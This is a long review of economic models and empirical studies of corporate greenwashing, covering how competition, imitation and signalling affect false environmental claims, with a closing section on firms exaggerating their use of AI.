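Each row below changes one quantity by 0.1 and leaves the rest of the example as it was:

| Change | Takeover threshold | Greenwashers when mimicry effectiveness is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 70% |
| Penalty rises to 0.2 | 0.67 | 63% |
| Premium rises to 0.9 | 0.67 | 63% |
| Mimicry cost rises to 0.5 | 0.75 | 55% |
| Green cost falls to 0.5 | 0.80 | 50% |

Making clean production cheaper helps most. For small changes, this is true whatever the starting values, as long as the premium exceeds the green cost. The ranking of the other measures can change with those values. Ille and Sanchez Carrera point out that raising the mimicry cost can do more than raising the penalty, but if the green cost in the example were 0.7 instead of 0.6, a small rise in the penalty would do more.

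Matters are worse when the premium is smaller than the green cost. Green firms then earn less than brown ones and die out, which leaves the industry either all brown or all greenwashing. Greenwashing wins if

ν > ρ ÷ (σ − μ + ρ)

With the other costs as before and a premium of 0.5, this threshold is 0.5, so an industry with a mimicry effectiveness of 0.45 would stay brown. If customers came to care a little more about the environment and the premium rose to 0.55, the threshold would drop to 0.4 and the whole industry would switch to greenwashing without making any of its factories clean.

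These numbers are only illustrations. Nobody has measured mimicry effectiveness in a real industry, and a premium worth 80% of a firm's ordinary profit is very large. Ille and Sanchez Carrera define the premium loosely so that it can include future profits and the benefits of a good reputation. The formulas are more useful for showing whether each quantity raises or lowers greenwashing than for predicting how much of it an industry will have.

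### Why greenwashing both attracts and deters

Ille and Sanchez Carrera argue that successful greenwashers encourage other firms to imitate them by showing that the practice is profitable, but also make the public more suspicious, which makes imitation riskier.

The deterrent effect comes from the profits in the model, since an additional greenwasher never makes greenwashing more profitable for anyone else and often makes it less so. The attraction comes from the replicator equation, where a strategy's growth is proportional to its current share. As more firms greenwash, more of the others see how profitable it is and have an example to copy.

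The model therefore assumes imitation, so its results are not evidence that real firms imitate each other. The final mixture of 70% greenwashing would be stable even if every cement maker worked out its own expected profit and ignored what the others had gained, because at that point no firm could do better by changing. A researcher who found an industry in that state could not tell whether imitation had brought it there.

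### Adding neighbours and memory

Companies compare themselves with only some of the firms in their industry, so Ille and Sanchez Carrera simulated 2,690 firms on a grid, each with up to eight neighbours. At the start, 93% of the firms were brown, 4% green and 3% greenwashing. In every period, each firm compared its average profit over the last eight periods with that of its most successful neighbour. It was more likely to switch to that neighbour's strategy the further behind it was.

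If a firm averages 120 and its best neighbour averages 150, for example, its basic chance of switching is 1 − 120/150, or 20%, less a small allowance for inertia. If a green firm's best neighbour is a greenwasher, its chance of switching also rises by an amount that depends on how many of its neighbours are greenwashers. With two greenwashing neighbours and four green ones earning similar profits, the increase is about 50 percentage points. Green neighbours have no such extra effect on greenwashers, so the peer effect assumed in the simulation favours greenwashing.

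Even so, more firms stayed green than the simple model predicts. With a premium of 0.75 and a mimicry effectiveness of 0.5, the formula gives 5.5% green firms, but the simulation settled at about 33%. Greenwashing spread quickly at first and suspicion peaked at 0.84, but small clusters of green firms survived and then expanded.

In the simple model, greenwashers would still have had a higher expected profit at that point, about 127 against 115 for green firms. The green firms lasted because firms copied only their neighbours, which slowed the spread of greenwashing through the clusters. The thresholds at which the industry switched between types of outcome stayed close to the values given by the formulas.

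In another version of the model, green firms' costs fell with experience and greenwashers became better at hiding the longer they escaped detection. Every firm eventually became green if the premium at least matched the initial green cost, and otherwise every firm stayed brown. This encouraging result may depend on how quickly each side improves. A firm's green cost halves once it has spent 30 more periods green than brown, whereas a greenwasher needs 100 periods without detection to hide perfectly and has to start again if the public catches it. Ille and Sanchez Carrera did not systematically test all combinations of their assumptions.

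In Ibrahim's (2026) university magazine article, *The Cost of Looking Green*, Ille says that highly competitive markets tend to support unethical behaviour, especially when information is hard to get. This model can't show whether that is true, because it doesn't measure how strongly firms compete for customers. In the model, a greenwasher collects the same premium whether one rival makes green claims or all of them do, which seems unrealistic.

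### Competition in quantities and prices

Boffa, De Bortoli and Nicolodi (2026), in *Green and guilty*, include competition directly. They also let each firm choose how much to invest in real environmental quality and how much to exaggerate it, instead of dividing firms into green firms and greenwashers. A company can therefore both invest and exaggerate, as Lacoste did.

Customers' perception falls somewhere between the truth and the firm's message:

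perceived quality = real quality + (1 − s) × exaggeration

Customers' sophistication is s. At s = 0 they believe everything, and at s = 1 they see the truth. Real quality costs a firm k × (real quality)² and exaggeration costs it g × (exaggeration)², where k and g are fixed numbers, so each additional unit of either costs more than the last.

Boffa and colleagues compare three markets with two products each. In the first, a monopolist sells both. In the second, two firms each decide how much to produce, and the price adjusts until everything sells. In the third, two firms each set a price. This last kind of competition is the fiercest when the products are substitutes, because a small price cut wins customers from the rival. In all three markets,

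real quality = α ÷ (M − (1 − s)² × k/g − 1)

where α is what customers would pay for the first unit of a product with no environmental appeal. Only M differs between the markets:

- Monopoly: M = 4kβ(1 + θ)
- Quantity competition: M = 2kβ(2 + θ)
- Price competition: M = 2kβ(2 − θ)(1 + θ)

Here β measures how fast the price falls as sales rise. θ is positive for substitutes, such as two brands of cement, and negative for complements, such as cement and the steel that reinforces concrete.

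Boffa and colleagues plot their results with both costs, k and g, at 0.7. Adding the illustrative values α = 10, β = 1, θ = 0.5 and s = 0.5 gives:

| Market | Real quality | Exaggeration | Claimed quality | Sales per product | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monopoly | 3.4 | 1.7 | 5.1 | 4.7 | 7.1 |
| Quantity competition | 4.4 | 2.2 | 6.7 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| Price competition | 5.3 | 2.6 | 7.9 | 7.4 | 5.5 |

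Real quality and exaggeration are both more than 50% higher under price competition than under monopoly, but exaggeration is always half of real quality.

The ratio stays fixed because both depend on sales in the same way. An extra unit of perceived quality lets a firm charge a little more for every item it sells, so it is worth more to a firm with larger sales. The firm adds real quality until the next unit costs as much as it brings in, which gives

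real quality = sales ÷ 2k

exaggeration = (1 − s) × sales ÷ 2g

Dividing the second line by the first cancels sales and leaves (1 − s) × k/g. In the example, this is 0.5 × 0.7/0.7, or 0.5. Competition can't change this ratio because it affects how much each product sells, but not how easily customers are fooled or what honesty costs.

Boffa and colleagues' formulas suggest that competing firms charge less, sell more and therefore gain more from anything that makes their product look better. They compare the effect of competition to companies innovating to escape their rivals, but the mechanism the formulas suggest is simpler.

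The order changes when the products are complements. At θ = −0.2, real quality is 10.1 under monopoly, 8.2 under price competition and 7.9 under quantity competition. If one company sells both cement and steel, making the cement look greener also helps it sell steel, whereas two separate companies would each ignore the benefit to the other. Companies that watch each other's environmental claims usually sell substitutes, so the results for substitutes matter more here.

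These results also show that the apparent effect of competition on greenwashing depends on how greenwashing is measured. Competition increases the absolute size of the exaggeration but does not change its size relative to real quality. Researchers using the standardised disclosure–performance gap would not detect any exaggeration, because every firm in the table claims 1.5 times its real quality.

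In this model, making customers harder to fool also lowers real quality. If s rises from 0.5 to 0.8 under price competition, exaggeration falls from 2.6 to 0.9 and real quality from 5.3 to 4.7. Customers give the firm less credit for its claims, so it sells less and has less reason to invest. In this example the drop in exaggeration seems worth the loss of quality, though with other numbers the loss could be larger.

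*Greenwashing Risks in Environmental Quality Competition* (2025) similarly finds that strict enforcement reduces greenwashing but can also reduce real environmental effort. In its model of two competing firms, a regulator may catch a greenwasher at any moment and fine it a share of all the revenue it has earned so far. The fine probably contributes to the drop in real effort because it also takes part of what the firm earned from real improvements.

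No firm in *Green and guilty* copies another. Alder and Birch exaggerate equally because they have the same costs and the same customers, which is a shared cause in Manski's sense. If cheaper advertising led Birch to exaggerate more, Birch would take sales from Alder. Alder would then exaggerate slightly less, which is the opposite of a bandwagon effect, at least when the firms sell substitutes.

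The weakest assumption in Boffa and colleagues' model is that only fully sophisticated customers correct for exaggeration. If every firm claims 1.5 times its real quality, a customer who noticed could divide each claim by 1.5 and learn the truth.

### Spending more to avoid being copied

*Greenwashing Under Competition*, published in *Manufacturing & Service Operations Management*, models a market in which one type of firm values social responsibility and another cares only about profit. Customers know that both types exist but can't see which is which, so they judge firms by their advertising and the responsible projects they can observe. The profit-seeking firm can try to pass for a responsible one by paying for visible projects, which the paper calls action-based greenwashing, or by advertising, which it calls message-based greenwashing.

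*Same Firms, Different Verdicts* (2026) explains that a signal is informative only if low-quality firms find it too expensive to imitate. The idea goes back to Michael Spence's 1973 work on how job applicants show their ability to employers. Any firm can print "low-carbon" on a bag of cement, but replacing a coal boiler costs enough that a low-quality firm may decide the reputation isn't worth it.

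*Greenwashing Under Competition* finds three outcomes, depending on how much influence advertising has. When the influence is low, the responsible firm and the profit-seeking firm behave differently without any special effort. When it is moderate, the responsible firm spends more on visible projects than it otherwise would so that the profit-seeking firm won't imitate it. When it is high, the profit-seeking firm greenwashes.

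A hypothetical numerical example shows the same pattern, assuming that greater advertising influence makes a responsible reputation worth more. Suppose Birch is the responsible firm and Alder cares only about profit. A basic environmental programme costs 20. Birch values it at 25 for its own sake, while Alder values it only for the reputation it brings.

| | Low influence | Moderate influence | High influence |
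|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a responsible reputation | 15 | 50 | 80 |
| Value to each firm if customers can't tell them apart | 9 | 30 | 50 |
| Alder's gain from copying the basic programme | −11 | 10 | 30 |
| Cost of a programme too expensive for Alder to copy | not needed | 52 | 82 |
| Birch's own valuation of that programme | not needed | 42 | 50 |
| Birch's total if it lets Alder copy | not relevant | 35 | 55 |
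| Birch's total if it overinvests | not relevant | 40 | 48 |

With moderate influence, Alder would gain 10 by copying the basic programme (30 − 20). To prevent this, Birch has to spend more than 50, the most that a responsible reputation could be worth to Alder. The larger programme leaves Birch with 40 (50 − 52 + 42), compared with 35 if it ran the basic programme and Alder copied it (30 − 20 + 25). Birch would prefer to run the basic programme without being copied, which would leave it with 55, but Alder would copy it.

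When influence is high, a responsible reputation is so valuable that only a programme costing more than 80 would deter Alder from imitating Birch. Birch does better by tolerating the imitation.

Competition matters most when customers can observe little of what firms do. *Greenwashing Under Competition* finds that greenwashing then persists if competition is weak, but the responsible firm overinvests and prevents it if competition is strong. A plausible reason is that looking the same as a rival costs more when the products are close substitutes, because customers who see no difference will choose on price. If stronger competition reduces the shared reputation in the last column from 50 to 40, Birch's total from letting Alder copy it falls from 55 to 45. That is less than the 48 it gets by overinvesting, so it now overinvests.

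In an earlier paper, *Bad greenwashing, good greenwashing*, Wu, Zhang and Xie (2020) modeled how greenwashing depends on how much customers can observe. When customers can observe little, the profit-seeking firm spends on visible projects and neglects hidden ones. This misleads customers but increases total spending on social responsibility. When customers can observe enough, the greenwashing stops, and the responsible firm may overinvest to keep it from returning. This extra spending shrinks as customers observe still more, presumably because a firm posing as responsible is then less likely to succeed even without it.

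A greenwasher in these models may pay for something useful. For example, Alder might plant real trees beside its main gate to draw attention away from its kilns. *Greenwashing Under Competition* finds that greenwashing harms consumers but can still increase total responsible activity and benefit society overall. Message-based greenwashing has no such benefit of its own, so a study that combined the two kinds could easily misjudge how much harm greenwashing does.

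Alder copies Birch so that customers will mistake Alder for a responsible firm, which only works while Birch has a good reputation. This motive is also different from the two that Lieberman and Asaba describe, which are believing that the other firm knows better and simply trying to keep up with it.

### Why the models disagree

Whether greenwashing can take over an industry depends heavily on how customers react to it. In Ille and Sanchez Carrera's model, customers become suspicious as false claims spread, but greenwashers who hide well enough can escape the consequences. In Boffa and colleagues' model, customers never learn, so every firm exaggerates a little unless customers are fully sophisticated. In *Greenwashing Under Competition*, customers treat expensive conduct as evidence, which gives an honest firm a way to set itself apart.

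The choices open to firms matter too. *How does corporate altruism affect oligopolistic competition?* (Candel-Sánchez and Perote-Peña, 2024) also studies two firms that use social responsibility to show customers what kind of company they are. But each firm can only choose whether to run a programme, so neither can overinvest to deter the other.

They find that stronger competition increases responsible activity when customers care little about a firm's motives. It can reduce that activity when customers care a lot, because most firms already run a programme and having one does little for a firm's reputation. As their products become more alike, firms do better by cutting prices and dropping the programme. If firms had been able to choose from a larger range of programmes, one might have tried to stand out by spending more.

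The models also differ on the effect of subsidies for clean technology. In Ille and Sanchez Carrera's example, lowering the green cost from 0.6 to 0.5 reduces the share of greenwashers from 70% to 50%. In Boffa and colleagues' model, cheaper real quality increases sales, which makes exaggeration more worthwhile. If the cost parameter k falls from 0.7 to 0.6 under price competition, real quality rises from 5.3 to 6.7 and exaggeration rises from 2.6 to 2.9, although exaggeration falls relative to real quality.

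The best test would be to see what happens after one firm starts to exaggerate more for its own reasons, such as hiring a new advertising agency. If Ille and Sanchez Carrera are right, its neighbours should copy it as long as the firm prospers. Boffa and colleagues' model predicts that close competitors will exaggerate slightly less. *Greenwashing Under Competition* suggests that a responsible rival may respond by spending more on projects that are hard to fake.

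## Does stronger competition produce more greenwashing or less?

Competition could reduce greenwashing, because rivals have the knowledge and motive to expose false claims. It could also increase it, if firms that refuse to exaggerate lose customers to firms that do. Researchers have found evidence for both effects, and have also studied whether competition changes how much firms pollute.

### Rivals who can check a claim

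*Greenwashing and product market competition* (Arouri, El Ghoul and Gomes, 2021) studied 324 American firms from 2005 to 2015. Competition reduced greenwashing, but the effect was clear only among firms with high environmental costs. Arouri and colleagues attribute the reduction to firms disclosing more information that was reliable and important.

That pattern is plausible, since honest figures matter more in a dirty industry. An investor who believes a false claim about Alder's kilns could lose a lot of money, whereas a software company's emissions hardly affect its value. However, the sample is small. It covers 324 firms over 11 years, with fewer than 3,564 observations because some data are missing.

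*"Supervision" or "Collusion"*, the study of Chinese listed companies, suggests that rivals check each other's claims. Birch runs the same kind of kiln as Alder, buys from the same suppliers and may employ some of Alder's former engineers. If Alder says it has halved its emissions without replacing any equipment, Birch will probably know this is false long before a customer does. Birch also loses sales if customers believe the claim, so it has a reason to complain to a regulator or a newspaper. Alder can foresee this and may decide not to make the claim.

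If this is right, firms should greenwash less when many others in their industry are nearby. The study tested this with 9,143 yearly observations of 1,213 companies from 2009 to 2019. It measured specialisation by dividing an industry's share of a city's jobs by its share of the country's jobs. If cement makers employ 4% of a city's workers and 1% of the country's, the city scores 4 for cement. A second measure captured how evenly the city's other jobs were spread across industries.

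A 1% rise in specialisation was associated with 0.18% less greenwashing, and a 1% rise in the diversity of other industries with 1.02% more. The study's proposed explanation for the increase is that firms in different industries trade with each other instead of competing. A builder that buys Alder's cement may keep quiet about a false claim by Alder because a scandal would also damage the builder's reputation. The study calls this "collusion", although it has no evidence that firms agreed to deceive anyone.

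The evidence for the mechanism is thin. Specialised cities had more competition among local listed firms, and companies in mixed cities did more business with local suppliers and customers, but neither finding shows that rivals checked claims or that customers ignored them. Greenwashing could also be lower in specialised cities because inspectors there understand the main industry. Specialisation reduced greenwashing more where the city government wrote more about the environment in its annual reports, which fits checking by officials at least as well as checking by rivals.

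The study adjusted for province and year but not for lasting differences between companies. It also used instruments based on a city's population in 1984, the ruggedness of its terrain and its railways in 1933. Greenwashing today cannot have caused any of these, but large, flat cities with old railways are probably richer and have more journalists, and either could affect greenwashing directly.

The reported sizes are also hard to believe. The researchers say they used the ordinary disclosure–performance gap, yet they report a standard deviation of nearly 12. The two scores in the gap each have a standard deviation of 1, so their difference cannot have a standard deviation above 2. A percentage change in the gap also has no clear meaning, because the gap averages zero. The directions of the two effects are more trustworthy than the sizes, because they stayed the same when the researchers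 used another agency's performance scores.

### Customers who want a lenient test

New York State licenses private garages, petrol stations and car dealers to test cars' emissions. During the period studied, it fixed the price at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages could not compete by charging less, but they could attract customers by passing cars that should fail. Doing so amounts to issuing a false environmental certificate. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) used 28 million tests from 11,423 facilities between 2007 and 2010 to see whether competition made garages more lenient.

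Garages had good reason to keep customers happy, because owners whose cars failed the test were 11% less likely to return the next year, and a regular customer was worth far more than the test fee. Servicing and repairing a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee, for example, cost over $2,200 a year, and about half of a garage's income from such work was typically gross profit.

Cheating was also fairly easy. The test reads fault codes from the car's computer, and a mechanic can erase them just beforehand. Some of the computer's self-checks then show as incomplete until the car has driven far enough. The rules allowed two incomplete checks on cars from model years 1996 to 2000 but only one on newer cars, so this trick was harder to use on the newer ones.

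Bennett and colleagues counted each facility's rivals within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks. Each additional rival raised the pass rate by 0.07 percentage points, or 0.09 after adjusting for the neighbourhood and the car's make, model, age and mileage. With 93% of cars passing, about 7,000 of every 100,000 would normally fail, and one more rival nearby meant that about 70 of those, or 1%, passed instead.

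Garages in busy areas might simply have had better mechanics. To test explanations like this, Bennett and colleagues compared different kinds of car and facility:

| Group | Change in pass rate for each additional rival (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Cars from 1996 to 2000 | +0.25 |
| Cars from 2001 onwards | about 0 |
| Established facilities | +0.07 |
| Facilities in their first year | +0.29 |
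| Ordinary cars | +0.11 |
| Luxury cars | −0.06 (not significant) |

The effect was strongest where cheating was easiest and where garages most needed customers. New garages, for example, could not offer an introductory discount, and 40% closed within a year. Owners of luxury cars were less likely to switch garages, so garages had less to gain by pleasing them. At 442 facilities that tested only their owners' vehicles, such as police cars, and had no customers to lose, pass rates did not rise with the number of neighbouring garages.

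The comparison by model year is a little less convincing than it looks, because it includes all the cars on each side of the cut-off. Older cars fail more often, so there are more opportunities for leniency whatever the rules. Still, better mechanics would not easily explain all of these differences together.

These garages were well placed to check each other, since they had the expertise, were within two blocks of one another, and lost business when a neighbour cheated. Leniency still increased with the number of rivals. The state carried out nearly 7,000 audits in 2010, revoking 66 licences and suspending 109. Bennett and colleagues suggest that honest firms should monitor their competitors privately when government monitoring is inadequate, but any monitoring these garages did was evidently insufficient.

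The main difference from ordinary greenwashing is that the car owner wants the false certificate, and the harm falls on people who breathe the exhaust. A shopper who pays extra for a sustainable shirt presumably wants the claim to be true. The closer parallel is a company that pays an outside firm to certify its emissions. Bennett and colleagues cite a study by Becker and Milbourn finding that bond ratings rose after a third rating agency entered the market. Companies that issue bonds pay for their ratings and prefer high ones.

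*Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023) found instead that competition deterred corporate misconduct in general. Firms that misbehaved later did worse in their product markets, but the effect was significant only for those under competitive pressure. Firms under such pressure also tended to spend more on safety, have fewer injuries and link executives' pay to ESG goals.

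Both results make sense if competition mainly gives customers other firms to choose from. Customers can leave a firm whose misconduct hurts them, but they can also leave an honest firm for one whose misconduct helps them. Even then, in a model by Thanassoulis (2022), markets with many small firms avoid widespread misconduct if the firms respond to new competitors by finding a niche, or if the ethical dilemma provokes an emotional response.

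### Pressure without money

Some evidence that competition increases greenwashing comes from ordinary corporate claims. *Going green or greenwashing* examined listed Chinese companies from 2009 to 2020, as the government extended its network of air-quality monitors to more cities. Firms in highly competitive markets were particularly prone to greenwashing after monitoring began, as were firms that had trouble raising money.

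A likely reason is that monitoring increased the pressure to look clean, while competition left firms with less money to reduce their pollution. If so, the study shows how competitive firms respond to a particular kind of pressure, not that competition always leads to greenwashing. A monitor on a city street also measures everyone's pollution together, so it can show that the air is bad but not whether Alder or Birch is responsible. A firm may therefore still get away with a false claim.

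### Does competition make firms cleaner?

Duanmu, Bu and Pittman, in *Does Market Competition Dampen Environmental Performance?*, studied what manufacturers did in the Chinese province of Jiangsu, using official ratings from 1 (black) to 5 (green). A firm that broke pollution standards in more than 60% of inspections was rated black. The ratings depended mainly on whether firms met these standards, so a company could not improve its rating just by writing a better report.

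China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001 and cut its import tariffs towards a common level, so industries with high tariffs lost the most protection from foreign competitors. Duanmu and colleagues compared how firms' ratings changed in industries that had started with higher and lower tariffs. Ratings in the two groups had followed similar paths before 2002, but afterwards they fell further in the industries that had started with higher tariffs.

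The fall was about 0.11 on the five-point scale for a 1999 tariff one standard deviation higher, much smaller than the 0.76 or so that the paper reports. The coefficient was −0.019 per percentage point of tariff, and the standard deviation was 5.91 points. The estimate was only borderline significant (p = 0.055), and it was not significant until the researchers allowed each city to follow its own path over time. Among firms with ratings in all six years, the coefficient was larger, at −0.053, which implies a drop of about 0.31.

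Duanmu and colleagues also found that competition lowered ratings more among firms that competed on cost than among firms that tried to stand out. They measured the effort to stand out by a firm's advertising spending relative to its industry, which seems reasonable. They measured competition on cost by the difference between sales and production costs as a share of sales. A luxury brand with very high prices would also score well on that measure, so the result for low-cost firms is harder to interpret.

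Pursiainen, Sun and Xiang report in *How Competitive Pressure Shapes Firms' ESG Performance* that competition seems to reduce American companies' environmental efforts too. They measured domestic competition by how closely firms' product descriptions matched their rivals'. A rise of one standard deviation in this measure was associated with a nearly 4% lower ESG score. Scores also worsened at firms facing more competition from Chinese imports.

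Firms cut expensive activities the most, including environmental investment, supplier training and outside sustainability audits. Firms that had trouble raising money made larger cuts, while those with long-term shareholders made smaller ones. Pursiainen and colleagues found that competition lowered ESG scores less but profits more in areas where people cared more about climate change.

This suggests that competition could increase greenwashing without any change in advertising. If Alder cancels a new filter but keeps describing its cement as low-carbon, the claim becomes less accurate. Cancelling the outside audit also makes the inaccuracy harder to detect. ESG scores cannot show whether firms did this, because the scores combine what firms say with what they do.

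### Imports with the opposite effect

Other research on American companies contradicts these results. In *The China Trade Shock and the ESG Performances of US Firms*, Xu and Wu (2022) also studied competition from Chinese imports and found that it improved companies' ESG performance, mainly because firms added good practices. To measure the effect, they used a change in American law that gave China permanent access to low tariffs, which Congress previously had to renew every year.

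Xu and Wu's January 2022 draft explains why import competition could either raise or lower American firms' ESG performance. Imports reduce profits, leaving less money for ESG projects, and Chinese exporters' weaker ESG performance may make American firms feel less need to do well. But an American firm might try to distinguish itself from cheap imports by being greener. Or it might move its most labour-intensive work abroad and concentrate on cleaner production at home. Its ESG performance could then improve even if the same pollution continued in another country.

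Tariff cuts also appear to have reduced carbon intensity. *When market frictions reduce carbon performance improves*, an article from the European Corporate Governance Institute, describes research that used large, unexpected cuts in American import tariffs to isolate the effect of competition. Rising prices are unlikely to explain the lower intensity, since import competition usually pushes prices down, but moving dirty production abroad might.

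China's Fair Competition Review System, introduced in 2016, requires officials to check whether new rules would unfairly restrict competition, for example by protecting local companies from outsiders. *Escape From the Competition* found that the system improved companies' ESG behaviour, partly by encouraging green innovation and lowering the cost of raising money. By contrast, a sudden rise in imports usually leaves firms with less to spend.

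The same study found that some firms responded with real improvements and others with "strategic brownwashing". That term usually means understating environmental achievements, perhaps to reassure investors who dislike spending on them. A firm that did this would have a lower disclosure–performance gap, but its reports would still be misleading. The finding therefore suggests that stronger competition need not make firms more honest, but it does not show that the policy increased greenwashing.

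### Explaining the differences

Competition can reduce greenwashing and make pollution worse at the same time. Suppose Alder has a standardised disclosure score of +1.0 and a performance score of −0.2, a gap of 1.2. New competitors cut its profits, so it abandons its environmental report and delays repairs to its filters. Disclosure falls to +0.4 and performance to −0.5. The gap is now 0.9, so Alder appears to greenwash less, but it pollutes more. Arouri and colleagues' results for claims are therefore compatible with Duanmu and colleagues' results for conduct.

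The effect of competition also depends heavily on whether anyone can check a claim. A competitor could test a statement that Alder's cement contains 30% recycled material, but would struggle to disprove that Alder "cares for the planet". Competitors also need somewhere to complain. FTI Consulting's *When Sustainability Claims Become Evidence* describes companies challenging rivals' green claims under laws on false advertising and unfair competition, and warns that public allegations can matter even when a lawsuit fails. The legal route exists, though FTI advises on such disputes and so has some interest in stressing the danger.

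A rival may still prefer to say nothing. If Birch exaggerates too, accusing Alder invites people to examine Birch's own claims. Checking by rivals probably works best while most firms in an industry are still fairly honest. Rivals can also discourage good conduct. Duanmu and colleagues cite interviews by Bansal and Roth with Japanese firms that avoided exceeding their industry's environmental norms because their peers would resent looking bad.

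The effect of competition also depends on what customers want. In New York, competition gave drivers more chances to find a lenient garage. Corporate buyers may behave similarly if they mainly need a green certificate for their own reports and care little whether it is accurate. The formal model in *Greenwashing Under Competition* gives a more hopeful result for markets where customers want the truth but cannot see it, because strong competition can lead a responsible firm to spend enough to set itself apart.

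Whether firms compete on cost or quality may explain some of the difference between China and the United States. Duanmu and colleagues report an average Herfindahl index of about 0.02 for Chinese manufacturers in the early 2000s, compared with 0.15 for the listed American firms that CSR researchers usually study. The industry classifications differ, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the Chinese markets were clearly much more fragmented. Many Chinese firms sold cheap goods to customers who cared mostly about price, and had little to gain from being greener, whereas an American brand facing cheap imports might have had more.

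That explanation does not settle why Xu and Wu disagree with Pursiainen and colleagues, since both studies examined the effect of Chinese imports on American companies. Pursiainen and colleagues' data start in 2002, after the change in trade law. Companies may have responded to the first threat of competition by adding green initiatives, then cut back as imports continued to grow. The two studies may also have used ESG scores that reward different things. To find out, researchers would need to apply both methods to the same companies, years and scores, and check the results against emissions from individual factories, including those abroad.

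The evidence on greenwashing in China is also inconsistent. Firms with many local competitors greenwashed less in *"Supervision" or "Collusion"*, but firms in competitive markets were more prone to greenwashing in *Going green or greenwashing*, which covered nearly the same years. Local competitors may be better than distant ones at checking claims, which would reconcile these results, but neither study tested this directly. The findings on public concern for the environment also conflict. It restrained greenwashing after the air monitors were installed, yet the harmful effect of mixed industrial clusters was stronger where concern was high.

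Records of complaints would be a better test. If rivals' checking reduces greenwashing, companies in competitive industries should bring more well-founded complaints against each other, and the claims that remain should be more accurate. If competition mainly encourages exaggeration, false claims should become more common, even where rivals could easily expose them.

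## What happens to honest rivals, and what stops the spread?

False environmental claims can hurt honest companies as well as customers. The economist George Akerlof used second-hand cars to set out the reasoning in 1970. Buyers who can't tell a sound car from a bad one, a "lemon", will pay only what an average car is worth. Owners of sound cars then stop selling, so average quality drops and the price falls again.

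The same could happen to low-carbon cement. Suppose that it costs Birch an extra 20 per tonne to make, and that builders would pay an extra 30 if they were sure the claim was true. Alder puts the same label on ordinary cement at no cost. Builders who can't tell the two apart pay according to the share of labelled cement that is genuine:

| Genuine share | Extra price | Birch's gain per tonne | Alder's gain per tonne |
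|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 27 | +7 | +27 |
| 80% | 24 | +4 | +24 |
| 50% | 15 | −5 | +15 |

When the genuine share is below two-thirds, Birch loses money on every tonne and has no commercial reason to keep its cleaner process. If it abandons that process, the share falls further, and the next honest firm is worse off.

False claims must pay off for long enough to damage honest rivals, and Chinese research suggests that they do. *Green Concept Hype and Corporate Performance* (Wang, Hao and Sun, 2024) found that companies that hyped their greenness did better in their product markets in the short run, particularly in competitive industries. The hype attracted media attention and made it easier to raise money, but it later increased the risk of a share-price crash. *Greenwashing's Dilemma* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2025) found that greenwashing first raised a company's market value, then lowered it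 over the next two years. An honest competitor short of cash might not be able to wait for that decline.

There is also some evidence that honest effort suffers. A 2024 paper by Cai Zhen and Wan Zhao found that greenwashing by a firm's peers reduced the firm's own green innovation, through both product and capital markets. Cai, Wan and two colleagues published *The Crowding-out Effect of Peer-Corporate "Greenwashing" on Green Innovation* in a Chinese economics journal in 2025. Their measure of peer greenwashing is the average among the other firms in an industry, so the usual concern about shared causes applies. For example, an industry whose technology is maturing might produce fewer green patents and more green publicity without either causing the other.

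### Inflated claims about AI

In *The Spillover Effects of Peer AI Rinsing on Corporate Green Innovation*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) adapted Cai and Wan's method to study "AI washing", in which companies exaggerate their use of artificial intelligence. If investors reward talk about AI, companies may put money and attention into such talk instead of cleaner technology. The study uses 55,745 yearly observations of 5,424 listed Chinese companies from 2006 to 2024.

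The researchers collected every sentence containing an AI-related keyword from the management discussion section of each annual report. They then trained ERNIE, a language model from the Chinese company Baidu, on about 6,000 sentences that people had labelled. The model sorted the rest into three groups: substantive sentences, such as one reporting 50 AI patent applications; merely descriptive ones, such as a promise to develop AI vigorously; and sentences unrelated to AI. On a separate set of sentences, the model was right more than 85% of the time.

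Li, Wen and colleagues turned the results into an index:

AI washing = ln(1 + share of AI sentences that are descriptive × number of AI sentences)

Multiplying the share by the total gives the number of descriptive sentences, so the substantive ones don't affect the score. A company with 20 descriptive sentences and 80 substantive ones scores 3.04, while a company with 10 descriptive sentences and nothing else scores 2.40. The company with far more real AI work to report is therefore rated the worse exaggerator.

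The outcome is the logarithm of one plus the number of green patent applications. These are the main estimates, with standard errors in brackets:

| Regression includes | Firm's own AI washing | Peers' AI washing |
|---|---|---|
| Own only | −0.142 (0.025) | – |
| Peers only | – | −0.097 (0.039) |
| Both | −0.120 (0.027) | −0.054 (0.041) |

In the second row, a one-unit rise in the peers' index goes with about 9% fewer green patent applications. A unit is a large change, roughly the difference between 6 and 18 descriptive sentences in a report. In the third row, the peer estimate is smaller, and chance could easily have produced it, although the paper marks it as statistically significant. Peers may exert some of their influence by leading a firm to exaggerate too, and the third regression would leave that part out of the peer estimate. But the lemons argument is about firms that don't exaggerate,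 and for them the evidence is weak.

The study's attempt to establish cause and effect has a more basic problem. It uses the industry's average AI washing as an instrument for a firm's own AI washing, which is valid only if the average affects the firm's green innovation solely through the firm's own AI washing. But the study also claims that AI washing by peers directly reduces a firm's green innovation, which would make the instrument invalid.

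Li, Wen and colleagues proposed that AI washing affects green patents through two channels, loss of market share and difficulty raising money. Companies that did more AI washing lost market share and scored worse on an index of access to finance, and allowing for these changes reduced the estimated effect on green patents by 13% and 16%. However, the finance index depends on a company's size and age, so it doesn't directly measure how lenders reacted to the company's claims. Both tests also cover only the companies that exaggerated. Customers who leave those companies may well go to honest rivals, which would help the rivals.

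A simulation of 200 firms and 1,000 customers has a similar gap between its conclusion and its results. The share of AI washers rose from 10% to 45%, and average investment in green innovation halved. The paper says honest firms had to cut back, but in its results their investment rose by 6%. The average fell because more firms had started exaggerating, and those firms invested little.

### When one firm is caught

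Exposing greenwashing ought to help honest firms by showing customers which companies not to trust. In *Greenwashing and market value of firms*, Xu, Tse and colleagues examined 121 news stories from 2016 to 2021 that accused 68 listed companies of greenwashing. The accused company's shares returned an average of 1.38% less than expected over the seven trading days around each story. The median shortfall was only 0.28%, so a few large losses account for much of the average. Losses were clear in Asia-Pacific markets, at 3.46%, but not in Europe. For many companies, the stock market seems to be a weak deterrent.

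Companies with higher ESG scores lost more, although the researchers had expected a good record to protect them. Investors may have been more disappointed in firms they had trusted. The study did not look at the accused companies' rivals.

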